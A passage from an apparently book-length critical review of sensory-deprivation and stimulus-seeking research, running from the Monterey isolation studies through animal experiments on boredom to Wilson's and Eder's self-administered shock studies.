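| 1 | 7.5 seconds of dinner music, or of soft white noise | No reliable difference between isolated men and controls |
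| 2 | A plain tone | Isolated men kept pulling slightly longer, but not reliably so |
| 3 | 7.5 seconds' relief from a moderately loud noise | After 20 minutes, 15 of 19 isolated men and 9 of 21 controls were still pulling |
| 4 | The same, after a warning that the noise might be unpleasant | 22 of 30 isolated men and 11 of 35 controls pulled at least seven times |

The first two experiments were poor tests of stimulus hunger. When the reward was music, most men in both groups kept it playing for nearly the whole half hour, which left the isolated men little room to show a stronger appetite. In the tone experiment the men were told only that "something may happen", and they pulled to find out what the experimenters were up to and whether the tones would change or could be saved up for later. The vague instructions made both groups curious. This curiosity is a sort of novelty seeking, but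 four days of deprivation did not reliably increase it.

The noise experiments clearly went against the simple idea of a hunger for stimulation. In the fourth, 46 per cent of controls never turned the noise off, compared with 17 per cent of isolated men. A third of the isolated men kept it off practically all the time. The lever, which alternated noise with silence, was arguably a source of variety itself, but a man who wanted variety would have let the noise come back. More of the isolated men than of the controls said the noise annoyed them, and fewer said it reminded them of pleasant things such as the sea.

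In their summary, Myers and colleagues write that the isolated men had a greater desire for "structured or meaningful auditory stimulation". Only one experiment, which used spoken messages about Turkey, supports this claim. The music experiment does not support it. In the closing chapter, they acknowledge that isolated men showed no greater appetite for tones and white noise, but they leave out music.

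### Men who sealed themselves off

The authors attributed the dislike of noise to what they called encapsulation. They thought many men got through the four days by building a sort of cocoon, staying quiet and passive and trying to avoid the outside world even in their thoughts. A voice or a tune excited these men but also made them resentful, because it reminded them of a more varied life they could not yet return to. By the end, many just wanted to be left alone until the four days were up.

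If this is right, a person may strongly desire novelty and still refuse a small amount of it. A prisoner who puts away a letter from home would be doing something similar. Former prisoners of war had described withdrawing in this way in their memoirs, though Myers and colleagues questioned how typical those accounts were.

Encapsulation can explain too much, because an isolated man who asks for stimulation counts as hungry for it, and one who refuses it counts as protecting himself from that hunger. The team's only measure of encapsulation was the men's own accounts. The idea predicts that men who withdrew early in their stay would last longer than men who did not, and the team could have checked this.

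There are simpler explanations. After days of silence a moderately loud noise may just sound louder than usual, and ordinary sounds irritated some men for a day after release. The tests also missed the men who wanted a change most badly. The team ran the first lever experiment after 48 hours and most of the others near the end of the stay, and by then many of the 65 men who left early had gone.

### Alert, when theory said drowsy

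The Monterey results are particularly hard to explain with Hebb's theory of low arousal, under which an under-aroused man should be sluggish and welcome a loud noise. After about 72 hours of isolation, 34 men took a test of watchfulness. Each held out a lever and released it as fast as he could whenever he heard one of 12 short tones spread over 48 minutes. Of the isolated men, 21 per cent missed a tone, compared with 35 per cent of controls tested in lit rooms and 65 per cent of controls tested in the dark. The isolated men were also quicker than the dark-room controls, and said they were less sleepy than either control group and had tried less hard.

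Myers and colleagues concluded that the isolated men were "hyper-alert" and that low arousal could not explain their results. Men deprived of stimulation might well respond readily to a tone. They might also have been better rested, since they had slept through much of the first day, while the controls had to lie down and listen for tones after ordinary days of light work. Zubek's laboratory had found a marked decline in watchfulness, but it had used a visual task and tested people after isolation had ended. Myers and colleagues could not say whether the two findings conflict.

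The isolated men also had mixed results on five short tests of thinking. They did worse than controls at listing words that begin with a given letter and at repeatedly subtracting seven from 100, better at repeating strings of digits, and about the same at mental addition and at a reasoning problem about making change.

The closing chapter concludes that isolation harms complex tasks and spares or helps simple ones. To fit this rule, it counts the reasoning problem as impaired and word-listing as unaffected, which contradicts the detailed results. Many isolated men complained that they could not concentrate, but those who complained most tended to score best, perhaps because they were trying harder.

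### Messages about the Turks

The propaganda experiment was the closest repeat of McGill's. The team changed the topic from ghosts to the Turks, about whom the soldiers had already given their opinions. It recorded two three-minute messages, one favourable and one unfavourable, and assigned each man the one that opposed his view. After 48 hours of isolation, 45 men could hear their message as often as they liked for 75 minutes. Sixty-four controls had the same choice.

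The isolated men asked for more replays. Most men in both groups asked for few and a handful asked for many, so the team compared how many in each group fell above the overall median. In the isolated group 58 per cent did, against 39 per cent of the controls, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This is fairer evidence of stimulus hunger than McGill's first-half and second-half comparison, because it sets isolated men against men who had not been deprived. The difference is smaller than the one McGill found with the talks on psychical phenomena. *Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change* (Suedfeld, 1963) reports that 9 of 14 isolated students there asked for a repeat and only 2 of 17 controls did, although the experimenters paid the controls extra to listen again.

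Like the requests at McGill, the replays are weak evidence of a desire for novelty in particular, since the men may only have wanted to hear a voice. The men also preferred the favourable message to the unfavourable one. Myers and colleagues wrote that isolated men had a greater desire for information even when it contradicted their beliefs, but every man in this experiment heard a message that contradicted his beliefs. Nobody tested whether isolated men would have been at least as eager for one that agreed with them.

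The isolated men were no more persuaded than the controls. The figures below are simple averages of the four subgroups that the team reported for each kind of man, and a higher number means a larger shift towards the message.

| Group | Higher intelligence score | Lower intelligence score |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated men | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Controls | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The more intelligent isolated men stood out because their views hardly changed. The team suspected that they had noticed the attempt to influence them and resisted it. The less intelligent isolated men changed their views about as much as controls who had spent the time working and going to the cinema. Yet the report's opening summary lists the less intelligent men as having been "influenced by simple propaganda", which gives the impression that isolation was the cause.

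The team based its general conclusion that isolation makes people easier to influence partly on two further experiments. In one, men judged patterns of tones after hearing recorded voices give wrong answers. Isolated men went along with the voices no more often than controls overall, though the less intelligent of those who had made mistakes beforehand did so more. In the other, the team read out lists that repeatedly paired the names of nationalities with pleasant or unpleasant words. Isolated men who did not see the purpose absorbed the associations more readily, but the difference disappeared once they left the cubicles. The evidence supports a temporary effect on some men when the influence is subtle, but not a general increase in susceptibility.

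### Suedfeld's student volunteers

Peter Suedfeld, then a doctoral student at Princeton, thought the Monterey message had failed for reasons unrelated to isolation. Some soldiers held strong opinions that a short recording would hardly shift. Some of the wording was extreme enough to give away the message's purpose. And men who could move about freely and replay the tape may not have been very deprived by the time they gave their opinions.

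He therefore chose students who were neutral about Turks, told them the experiment was about memory, and played the recording once. It made a strong case for the Turks, followed by a slightly weaker case against them. Thirty students heard it after nearly 24 hours on a bed in a dark, quiet chamber. Thirty others heard it after the same period around Princeton, mostly in the library and a laboratory basement. He measured attitudes on a scale from 3 to 21, with 12 as neutral.

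The isolated students moved 2.5 points in favour of the Turks, and the controls 0.33. Suedfeld had also used a sentence-completion test to sort the students by how they handled conflicting information. Isolated students with the simplest style of thinking moved 4.2 points, an intermediate group 2.3, and the most flexible group 1.0, which could have been chance. He took this to mean that isolation had made some students seize on the first argument and fail to weigh the second against it. The isolated students and the controls remembered the passage equally well, so better listening did not explain the difference.

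Suedfeld found an effect where the Monterey studies had not, but he changed several things at once, so his study cannot show which change mattered. His subgroups had only ten students each, and he kept spare students to replace any who missed appointments or asked to leave. His results bear on persuasion much more than on a novelty drive, because his participants could not request more stimulation.

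Suedfeld's more relevant finding is that the isolated students rated the passage more favourably than the controls did. On one theory, people come to like a message because it has changed their minds, but the students who changed most did not like it most. Suedfeld thought a hunger for stimulation explained the ratings better, because after a day of darkness and silence the students welcomed even a passage about the Turks.

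### The panic button

All of these results come from volunteers who knew they were in an unusual experiment. In 1964 the psychiatrist Martin Orne and his colleague Karl Scheibe tested how that knowledge could affect volunteers. They treated ten people like subjects in a deprivation study by taking a medical history, leaving a tray of emergency drugs in view, having each person sign a release form and pointing out a "panic button" for getting out. They told ten others that they were a control group. All twenty then spent four hours alone in the same well-lit room, with food, water and a simple optional task. Nobody was deprived of light or sound, but the first ten showed significantly more of the impairments that other laboratories had attributed to sensory deprivation.

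The Monterey study had similar cues. Doctors and psychiatrists had cleared the men, the team had asked them to think hard before volunteering, and someone listened to them around the clock. The controls knew they had not been picked and were both disappointed and relieved.

The Monterey team knew Orne's argument from his earlier papers and tried to answer it. The team put 120 similar soldiers in the cubicles for half an hour, described the four-day experiment to them, and asked them to predict how isolated men would answer its questionnaire. If the isolated men had been acting out what anyone would expect, the predictions should have been accurate. The predictions were right in only 5 of the 23 areas the questionnaire covered, and flatly wrong in 8.

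On a checklist of moods, however, the predictions were close. The soldiers predicted an average score of 35.6 during isolation, and the actual average was 37.8. The low mood at Monterey is therefore weak evidence, since men who had spent only half an hour in a cubicle could predict it. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that expectation may have influenced such general answers, but a few pages later they entirely rule out subjects' cooperation as an explanation for their findings.

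Some of the results are hard to explain by the men's expectations. A soldier acting the part of a deprived man would have done worse at detecting tones and repeating digits, but the isolated men did better. The daily increase in restlessness would also have taken some skill to fake. But reports of visions are very open to suggestion. In a pilot study, the team told some men that seeing things in the dark was normal and others that only psychiatric patients reported it, and the second group reported fewer and simpler sensations.

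Orne and Scheibe showed that cues can produce the symptoms of deprivation in an afternoon, but not that cues produced them in every earlier study. They also tested thinking and perception, not how much people wanted something to look at or listen to. Their criticism applies less to a request for a fifth replay than to a description of one's feelings. It still applies, because offering unlimited replays suggests that the experimenter expects someone to use them.

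### Hallucination studies since Monterey

Later researchers have mostly used shorter or narrower forms of deprivation. In 2004 Lotfi Merabet and colleagues reported that 10 of 13 sighted people saw things that were not there, ranging from spots of light to faces and landscapes, while blindfolded for five days. A blindfold leaves hearing, touch and conversation intact, so these people, like Doane's mask-only students, still had novelty and company. In 2009 Oliver Mason and Francesca Brady put 19 volunteers in a dark, echo-free chamber for 15 minutes. Odd perceptions increased even in that time, especially among volunteers the researchers had chosen because they were prone to them.

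Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues (2026) survey this research in *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* and state that short periods of deprivation rapidly bring on visual, auditory or tactile hallucinations in healthy people. They give no subject numbers or rates and did not grade the quality of the studies. Without a comparison like Monterey's, it is hard to know how many of these experiences anyone would notice just by lying down in the dark and paying attention.

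The favoured explanation, which Marazziti and colleagues call the deafferentation theory, is still essentially Doane's idea that brain areas become oversensitive without their usual input. The best examples are people with failing sight who see detailed scenes, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome, and people with failing hearing who hear music, in both cases without any mental illness. People who are suggestible or prone to fantasy are also more likely to hallucinate in experiments, which fits both Orne's argument and the large differences between individuals at Monterey.

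Darkness may not be necessary for people to see lights. Lindahl, Kaplan and colleagues interviewed 28 Buddhist meditators for *A phenomenology of meditation-induced light experiences* (2014). Nine described seeing lights, such as coloured globes or a white glow, although none had been on a retreat held in darkness. They suggest that long periods of stillness and narrow attention affect perception much as sensory deprivation does. The interviews do not establish how common these experiences are, because the researchers recruited only people who had already had a significant, unexpected or difficult experience while meditating.

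## How hard people and animals work for stimulation after deprivation

At Monterey, deprivation did not make soldiers keener on dinner music or a plain tone. Either they had no special appetite for stimulation, or Myers and colleagues had offered them the wrong kind. Austin Jones, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, could distinguish between these explanations in the 1960s because he varied what each button press produced.

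### Jones and the unpredictable lights

Jones's volunteers sat in the dark and could press a button to see a series of coloured lights. He varied how predictable the order of the lights was, and measured this with information theory, which Claude Shannon had published in 1948. If each light is either red or green, and p is the chance, given the lights so far, that the next one is red, then the next light carries on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits of information. This is zero if every light is red, about 0.47 bits if red comes up nine times in ten at random, and one bit, the maximum for two colours, if red and green are equally likely.

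This measure distinguishes information from change. A series that alternates between red and green changes at every step but carries no information once the viewer learns the pattern. A random series changes colour only about half the time but never becomes predictable. Jones called the amount of change "fluctuation" and varied it separately, along with the complexity of the stimuli.

In 1961 Jones and two colleagues found that people pressed faster the longer they had gone without anything to see. According to Zubek, the rate rose in a straight line for at least the first two days of deprivation. This is much better evidence of a growing appetite than the McGill University students' requests, because Jones compared different periods of deprivation. In 1967 he and a colleague named McGill found that pressing also rose in a straight line with the information in the lights. Jones concluded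 that his volunteers wanted information more than complexity or fluctuation.

His conclusions help explain the weak result with tones at Monterey. Ludvigh (1970), in *Extraversion and Need for Sensory Stimulation*, quotes Jones's view that stimuli that never vary, such as short pure tones, reward people "minimally or not at all". Once a soldier had heard the tone, pulling the lever again gave him no new information. Music does vary, but nearly everyone at Monterey played it almost non-stop.

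People's appetite for information also seems to ease once it is satisfied. *Extraversion and Preferred Level of Sensory Stimulation* (Ludvigh, 1971) describes a 1966 experiment by Thornton in which people who had already had as much visual information as they wanted pressed less for sounds. Tired eyes cannot explain this, and neither can boredom with the lights, which should have made sounds more attractive.

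### Adding hunger and pain

Jones also found that hunger and electric shock, which have nothing to do with lights, increased the pressing. Hull's theory of drives predicts that a hungry man in the dark will press harder for lights. The result suggests that a lack of information can combine with other drives in the way Hull thought hunger and thirst did.

Hebb's theory of low arousal seems to predict the opposite of Jones's result, since hunger and shock should raise arousal and so reduce the need for outside stimulation. Ludvigh's own study of 120 male students also went against Hebb, as those with higher internal arousal preferred more light and sound. But a simpler explanation of Jones's result, which involves neither theory, is that people who are hungry or in pain may watch coloured lights to distract themselves.

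Jones kept part of Hebb's idea. He thought that both too much and too little information create a drive, and that people act to stay at a level in between. If so, a person coming out of a noisy control room should prefer the predictable lights.

Ludvigh doubted that Jones had found a drive for information. Any sudden stimulus can rouse the cortex, so unpredictable lights may simply be better at waking people up. Ludvigh preferred a more flexible version of the arousal theory but acknowledged its difficulties. In deprivation studies, people's brain waves slow, which suggests low arousal. But their skin response, which reflects sweating, falls for an hour or two and then climbs until the end of the session, which suggests rising arousal. Anyone who proposes that people seek stimulation to correct their arousal therefore has to specify which kind of arousal they mean.

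### Pictures, sounds and stock reports

Other laboratories compared isolated volunteers with people who had spent the time normally. Marvin Zuckerman isolated volunteers for eight hours, and Goldstein for 24 hours. In both studies the isolated volunteers pressed a button for sights and sounds more often than the controls did, and they pressed more for sights than for sounds. Zuckerman and Haber tried to make sights and sounds equally attractive and still found a preference for sights. The volunteers most distressed by isolation were also the most eager to press the button.

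Confinement could also explain the results of these experiments, because the controls had just come in from the street and so had been free to move around as well as having plenty to see. Thomas Myers, the first author of the Monterey report, addressed this at the US Navy's research institute in Maryland by confining the controls too. Smith, Myers and Johnson (1967), in *Stimulation Seeking Throughout Seven Days of Sensory Deprivation*, kept 40 sailors alone in small, dark, quiet rooms for a week. Another 20 lived in the laboratory but had lights and recreational materials, and could talk to another man over an intercom if both wished. On days 1, 4 and 7, each man could listen to boring stock reports for up to an hour.

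On days 4 and 7 the isolated men listened to stock reports significantly more than the controls did. Zubek reported that the isolated men's listening time rose from test to test while the controls' fell. The controls were growing tired of the reports, but the isolated men wanted more. These results confirm the McGill anecdote with a proper comparison group and over a longer period.

Nineteen of the 40 isolated men asked for early release, compared with one of the 20 controls. How much a man listened on the first day, about six hours into isolation, predicted whether he would later ask to leave. The men still there on day 7 were not typical of those who began, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The isolated men also had no one to talk to, so they may have listened to the stock report partly to hear a human voice.

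The sailors did not have to work to listen. Rossi and Solomon measured the wish to get out more directly. During three hours of deprivation, their volunteers could press a button to shorten the session, but not to leave at once. They pressed more when each press earned more time off. About a third never tried to earn any, and in another short experiment, by Ludvigh, about a third of the students did not switch on the light or sound available to them. If everyone has an appetite for stimulation, a few hours of deprivation do not bring it out in everyone.

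### Two weeks at Manitoba

From 1959, Zubek and his colleagues at the University of Manitoba isolated volunteers for one to 14 days. The chamber had a translucent dome, a television camera and double doors in the floor, through which staff passed food and tests without meeting the volunteer. Zubek's review of stimulus seeking relied on experiments at Pittsburgh, in Maryland and elsewhere, but his own laboratory's findings show how longer isolation affected people's motivation and senses.

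After 14 days of perceptual deprivation, volunteers were unable to settle to studying or other activities for between less than a day and eight days, with an average of three and a half. The loss of motivation tended to last longer in people whose brain waves had slowed more (a rank correlation of 0.67). A simple comparison with hunger would predict a burst of activity after release, because people who have fasted usually eat eagerly when food returns. Several days after the experiment, one volunteer asked to go back in, the opposite of what a starved person would do.

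Another Manitoba experiment suggests that people may partly adapt to a shortage of stimulation instead of seeking to end it. Volunteers spent a week in total darkness, with normal sounds, smells and things to touch. Afterwards they were more sensitive to touch, pain, sound and smell, and most of these gains lasted for days. Zubek took this as support for Duane Schultz's idea of "sensoristasis", a balance of sensory input that the nervous system maintains partly by becoming more sensitive when input falls. People with sharper senses may get more stimulation from a faint sound, and so may not work as hard to find a louder one.

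During a week of perceptual deprivation, the alpha rhythm slowed by 0.60 cycles per second in volunteers who exercised and by 1.21 in those who did not. If slowed brain waves are part of what makes isolated people seek stimulation, then exercise can relieve some of the need without providing any new information about the world.

### Monkeys that worked for a view

The classic animal experiments began in 1953, when Robert Butler at the University of Wisconsin shut rhesus monkeys in a box with two small doors, each marked with a card of a different colour. If a monkey pushed the door with the correct colour, it opened and the monkey could look out at the laboratory for 30 seconds. The monkeys learned which colour to push with no other reward, and in longer sessions they kept pushing for many hours.

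Butler later varied how long the monkeys had been without a view. They opened the window more often after two hours than after none, and more often still after four, but eight hours added little. They worked hardest to see another monkey, less hard to see a moving toy train, and least to see an empty room. A lone monkey that opens a window to look at another monkey may want company at least as much as novelty.

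In *Self-maintained visual stimulation in monkeys after long-term visual deprivation*, Wendt, Lindsley and colleagues (1963) raised newborn monkeys in the dark for 16 months, apart from an hour of unpatterned light a day. When the monkeys could press a lever for the same kind of light, they pressed far more than normally reared monkeys and seemed insatiable. The light was not new to them, and they could not learn anything from it. But the monkeys had missed most of the experience through which sight normally develops, so their behaviour may reflect lasting damage rather than an appetite that a few days of ordinary light would satisfy.

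A later experiment, described in the 1978 *Perception* article *Effects of red light and loud noise*, let monkeys move between two featureless chambers. They went back and forth faster in red light than in blue, and faster in loud noise than in quiet. The timing fitted a Poisson process, in which the chance of leaving at any moment does not depend on how long the monkey has been there. If dissatisfaction with an unchanging room had been building up, the monkeys should have become more likely to leave the longer they stayed. The researchers suggested instead that monkeys check their surroundings as often as they expect them to change.

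### Mink in bare cages

Keepers often call inactive caged animals bored, apathetic or depressed without saying how to tell these states apart. In *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, Meagher and Mason (2012) predicted how each state would change an animal's interest in stimuli. Bored animals should be more interested in all stimuli, even unpleasant ones, while apathetic animals should be less interested in all of them. Animals that have lost the ability to feel pleasure, a core symptom of depression, should lose interest specifically in rewards.

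For about seven months, 16 mink lived in plain wire cages with a nest box. Another 13 also had a tunnel to a second cage, twice as wide, with running water to wade in, shelves, toys and a new object every month. Meagher and Mason then presented the mink with ten stimuli over eight days, for five minutes each.

| Intended effect | Stimuli |
|---|---|
| Unpleasant | A puff of air, a handling glove, the silhouette of an eagle, bobcat urine |
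| No obvious meaning | A plastic bottle, a maraca, peppermint scent, a scented candle |
| Attractive | A moving toothbrush to chase and, for males only, female faeces |

The mink from bare cages touched every kind of stimulus sooner. They also spent longer looking at and touching the stimuli, but when each kind was analysed separately, this difference was reliable only for the objects and smells with no obvious meaning. When Meagher and Mason analysed all ten stimuli together, the bare-cage mink showed more interest on all three measures. They also ate more treats but no more of their ordinary food, so they were probably not just hungrier. The difference in treats was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

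This is the pattern that boredom predicts, and it resembles the McGill students' requests for talks on alcohol, but there are other possible explanations. The enriched mink had water and toys at the other end of a tunnel, and the experimenters skipped a test if a mink would not come back for it. A candle may have seemed dull to these mink only because they had something better to do. The bare cages also had less space and no water to wade in, as well as less novelty.

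The labels on the stimuli were not entirely reliable either, since bobcat urine hardly frightened the mink. Hintze, Heigl and Winckler (2024) checked such labels for pigs in *Towards a task to assess boredom-like states in pigs* by showing 12 stimuli to 39 pigs one at a time, and had to reclassify five of the stimuli. An animal's approach to a stimulus shows that it will put up with something unpleasant for stimulation only if the stimulus really is unpleasant.

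Hintze and colleagues report that a second mink experiment repeated the main finding. In a third, mink spent less time in contact with the stimuli after moving to enriched cages, as expected if stimulation can satisfy their appetite for it. Laboratory ferrets also spent less time with unpleasant and ambiguous stimuli when they had access to a playroom, but the playroom contained a familiar person as well as toys, so it gave them both company and novelty.

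Meagher and Mason also looked for a sign of boredom in everyday behaviour. Mink that spent more time lying still with their eyes open tended to show more interest in the stimuli on some measures, while mink that paced tended to show less. None of these links remained significant after correction for multiple tests. If the links are real, keepers who look for boredom in restless animals may overlook it in those that lie still and awake.

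### Mice that chose a puff of air

Experiments in which people give themselves electric shocks when left with nothing to do prompted a similar test in mice. Yawata, Shikano and colleagues (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice*, put mice in a small chamber with a hole in the wall. A mouse that poked its nose into the hole got a puff of air in the face. Mice normally dislike this, and in a separate test they stayed in a lit room to avoid a dark one where they had received the puff.

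Each of 23 mice alternated between 15 minutes in an empty chamber and 15 minutes in one with a ladder and a seesaw. They poked 2.1 times as often in the empty chamber. Pokes increased during the first 12 minutes of an empty session, which suggests that the motive was building up, but pokes did not increase from one day to the next.

Mice might poke holes more in the empty chamber simply because they aren't spending time on toys such as the seesaw. Yawata and colleagues tested this in ten mice with a hole that did nothing. These mice also poked more in the empty chamber, so having nothing else to do explains part of the effect. But the increase was larger when the hole delivered a puff. Five more mice could choose between a hole that delivered a puff and one that didn't, and the puff hole got a larger share of their pokes in the empty chamber than in the one with toys.

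The mice poked more overall when the hole did nothing, so the puff still deterred them. An empty chamber seems to have made them more willing to tolerate it. They came closer than the isolated sailors to accepting something unpleasant for the sake of stimulation, though a brief puff of air is only mildly unpleasant.

Yawata and colleagues also measured dopamine, a signalling chemical, in part of the striatum, a deep brain region involved in reward. Dopamine rose there when the mice ate. When the experimenters delivered a puff unprompted, dopamine rose briefly and then dropped. When a mouse sought out a puff, dopamine rose before and during the poke. This rise was larger than with an unprompted puff, but the drop afterwards was just as large. Pokes into a hole that did nothing produced no change. The researchers concluded that looking forward to the puff was rewarding while the puff itself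 remained unpleasant.

Seven of the 32 mice developed what Yawata and colleagues called an intense state, poking more than 2.4 times a minute. Six of the seven first did so in the empty chamber, but afterwards they kept poking at a high rate even when they had toys. Their dopamine no longer dropped after the puff. Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors and is prescribed for alcohol dependence, seemed to prevent the intense state. None of the 16 mice given it reached that state, although with groups this small the difference was only just significant.

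These seven mice kept seeking the puff after the shortage of stimulation had ended, whereas hunger eases with eating. A period with nothing to do may have started a habit that then continued without it, as happens with some drugs. A theory of a novelty drive therefore has to allow for an animal that begins acting to its own disadvantage because of monotony but continues for other reasons.

### Rats and a dull job

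Empty rooms and bare cages deprive animals of many things besides novelty. *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* (Burn, Ng and Parker, 2025) compared two versions of a task that differed almost only in variety. Twenty rats did both versions, on different days. In each version, a rat dug for food in one of two bowls, ten times in 20 minutes. The flavour, the digging material, and the tile and stone that marked the bowls changed on every trial in the varied version and stayed the same in the monotonous one.

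Before the experiment, the rats had learned that climbing on an upturned box would get them back to their home cage. In the last four minutes, the rats doing the monotonous task touched this exit box about 3.4 times a minute, compared with 2.3 in the varied task. There was no such difference at the start. This could mean that they wanted to leave because nothing was changing.

But none of the other behaviours the researchers analysed differed reliably between the two versions. The rats fed as readily in both, and gave about as many of the ultrasonic chirps that researchers associate with pleasure. With more than a dozen comparisons, one difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Three rats jumped out of the arena, all during the varied task. Burn and colleagues suggested several reasons for the weak result. The task may have been too short to bore the rats, or more interesting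 than their home cages even when it was repetitive. The rats were also tested alone, when they would normally be asleep, so they may have been too stressed to care about variety.

### New things or any change at all

The studies agree most on the simplest signs of a drive: people and animals seek more stimulation as deprivation increases, and they come to accept poor stimuli. The studies disagree about what deprived people and animals want.

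| Study | What the work brought | Was it new? | Sign of a drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's volunteers | Coloured lights | Yes, when unpredictable | Seeking rose with deprivation and with information |
| Navy sailors | Stock reports | Barely | Seeking rose over a week, for poor stimuli |
| Butler's monkeys | A view of the laboratory | Partly | Seeking rose for up to four hours |
| Monkeys raised in the dark | Plain light | No | Very high demand for a poor stimulus |
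| Bare-cage mink | Ten objects, smells and other stimuli | Mostly | Interest in poor and unpleasant stimuli |
| Mice in an empty chamber | The same puff of air | No | Seeking rose within a session, at a cost |
| Rats at a dull task | Nothing (the exit box did not let them out) | No | One weak sign of wanting to leave |

A person or animal that wants novelty should lose interest in a stimulus as it becomes familiar, and should prefer a less predictable one when both offer the same amount of light or sound, while one that wants stimulation of any kind should be content with the same thing again. The mice fit the second description, as did monkeys raised in the dark. The mice had met the puff the day before testing began, it was the same every time, and their interest in it did not decline over three days.

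Students in Ludvigh's 1970 experiment also worked for stimulation, though to a lesser extent. After 15 minutes without stimulation, 54 of them could press buttons during the next 15 minutes to switch on a plain white light or a steady hiss. They held the buttons down for longer when the buttons worked than when they did not, even though the light and hiss never changed. But five of them were afraid of the dark and used many times as much light as the others. Ludvigh had also told everyone to press in whatever way made them comfortable, which may have encouraged them to turn on the light.

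Jones's work is the main evidence for a drive for novelty itself, because he varied information separately from the amount of change and found that people pressed for information. This can be reconciled with the other studies if a deprived animal takes any stimulation when only one kind is available, but chooses the more informative kind when it can. In that case, the usual experiment, with one lever and one reward, cannot reveal a drive for novelty even if there is one.

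Jones's result still does not show that deprivation makes people want novelty in particular. That would require the preference for unpredictable lights over predictable ones to grow with hours in the dark. If pressing for both kinds of light rose by the same proportion, deprivation would only be making people press more for whatever they already liked.

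## Fifteen minutes alone with an electric shock button

In the experiments with stock reports and coloured lights, isolated people worked for dull but harmless stimuli. Another experiment became famous because the stimulus was painful, so choosing it was a more drastic act. Timothy Wilson, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and seven colleagues described it in *Just think* (2014), a report on 11 studies of people with nothing to do but think.

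In most of the studies, participants put away their phones and pens, sat in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes and tried to entertain themselves with their thoughts. About half of them rated their enjoyment at or below the middle of a nine-point scale. In one study, 15 people did this at home while 15 others read, listened to music or browsed the web. Enjoyment averaged 3.2 for those who only thought and 6.9 for the others. Study 10 tested whether people would choose even an unpleasant activity over doing nothing.

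### Study 10

Fifty-five undergraduates rated several stimuli, including attractive photographs and a mild electric shock. They also said how much of an imaginary $5 they would pay to have each one again, or to avoid it. Forty-two said they would pay to avoid the shock. Each student then sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that delivered the same shock. Beforehand, the experimenters explained at some length that pressing it was entirely optional.

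Published accounts of the results give different percentages because some count all 55 students and others only the 42 who would have paid.

| Students counted | Men who pressed | Women who pressed | All who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 17 of 24 (71%) | 8 of 31 (26%) | 25 (45%) |
| The 42 who would have paid | 12 of 18 (67%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 (43%) |

Wilson's team reported the second row because pressing the button is surprising only if the person dislikes the shock. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures for all 55 participants.

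Most of those who pressed the button did so once or twice, but one student who had said he would pay to avoid the shock gave himself 190, about one every five seconds. Another student, who had not said this, took 119. The other 41 students who had said they would pay gave themselves about 49 shocks in total over more than ten combined hours alone.

### What the pressing meant

Wilson and his colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they preferred a shock. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which an act becomes attractive because it interrupts something worse. The team suggested that people find it hard to daydream pleasantly on demand because they must invent a scene and experience it at the same time. But giving people a few minutes to plan their thoughts did not reliably increase their enjoyment, and the students in Study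 10 had not been thinking mainly about their worries.

Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) re-examined the data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and disagreed. Of the 42 students, 24 never pressed the button and only seven pressed it more than twice. A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everyone spent nearly all of the time thinking. Students rated the shock only mildly unpleasant, at an average of 4.12 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral. On average they found the period somewhat enjoyable, and those who pressed the button enjoyed it no less than those who did not.

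Wilson's team had also asked the students why they pressed. Of the 18 who did, 14 mentioned curiosity about the shock or its effects, and four mentioned boredom. Twelve of the 18 had been thinking happily about things like friends and beach holidays, and none described unpleasant thoughts.

In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) wrote that they began the research expecting people to enjoy their thoughts. They compared thinking to a film trailer that viewers rate well below everyday activities, with many checking their phones and some choosing to take a shock while it plays. In their studies, 32 to 54 per cent of participants admitted breaking the rules by doing something else.

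Wilson and colleagues did not accept curiosity as an explanation, because every student had already felt the shock and the 42 had said they would pay to avoid another. Many of the curious students wanted to know whether it would hurt as much the second time, and the researchers asked why anyone who was enjoying their thoughts would want to find that out. They added that people often make up reasons for their behaviour afterwards. Students had rated the whole period, including any shocks. If shocks relieved boredom, those who pressed would end up about as content as those who did not.

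This last argument is a good answer to Fox's point about enjoyment. The argument about made-up reasons helps Wilson less, because without the students' explanations the only evidence left is that they pressed the button, which curiosity could also explain. A student who has felt one shock still can't be sure what a second will feel like, and the students' offers to pay involved no real money.

Study 10 had no comparison group that sat with the same button and something interesting to do, so neither side can tell from it how many students would have pressed the button anyway.

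### Eder's four experiments

Andreas Eder's group at the University of Würzburg repeated the procedure with 254 participants in four experiments, which differed mainly in the buttons participants could press. Wilson's shock had been unpleasant to only 58 per cent of his students, so Eder's group adjusted the current for each person. They set the "familiar" shock 30 per cent above the level the person called slightly painful. A longer burst of pulses at the same current made a stronger shock, and a shorter burst made a weaker one. A fourth button gave a shock of random strength.

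The design could separate three motives. People who want to escape their thoughts with the least pain should choose the weakest shock. Thrill-seekers should favour the strong or random ones, and people curious about uncertain outcomes should favour the random one. In an earlier experiment by Hsee and Ruan, people killing time with prank pens most often clicked the ones that might or might not shock them.

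| Experiment | Participants | What was on offer | Took a shock | Median number of shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | Familiar, weaker, stronger and random | 89% | 10 |
| 2 | 59 | The same, after trying each one once | 80% | 22 |
| 3 | 34 | No shock, weaker, familiar and stronger, after trying each one once | 88% | 28 |
| 4 | 91 | Familiar only, for six minutes, with help in thinking | 59% | 1 |

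In the first experiment, most participants tried all four kinds of shock. Eder and colleagues write that participants chose the familiar shock least, but the evidence is thin. The only reliable difference was that people took fewer familiar shocks than weaker ones. The median participant took three familiar shocks, three weaker ones, two strong ones and two random ones.

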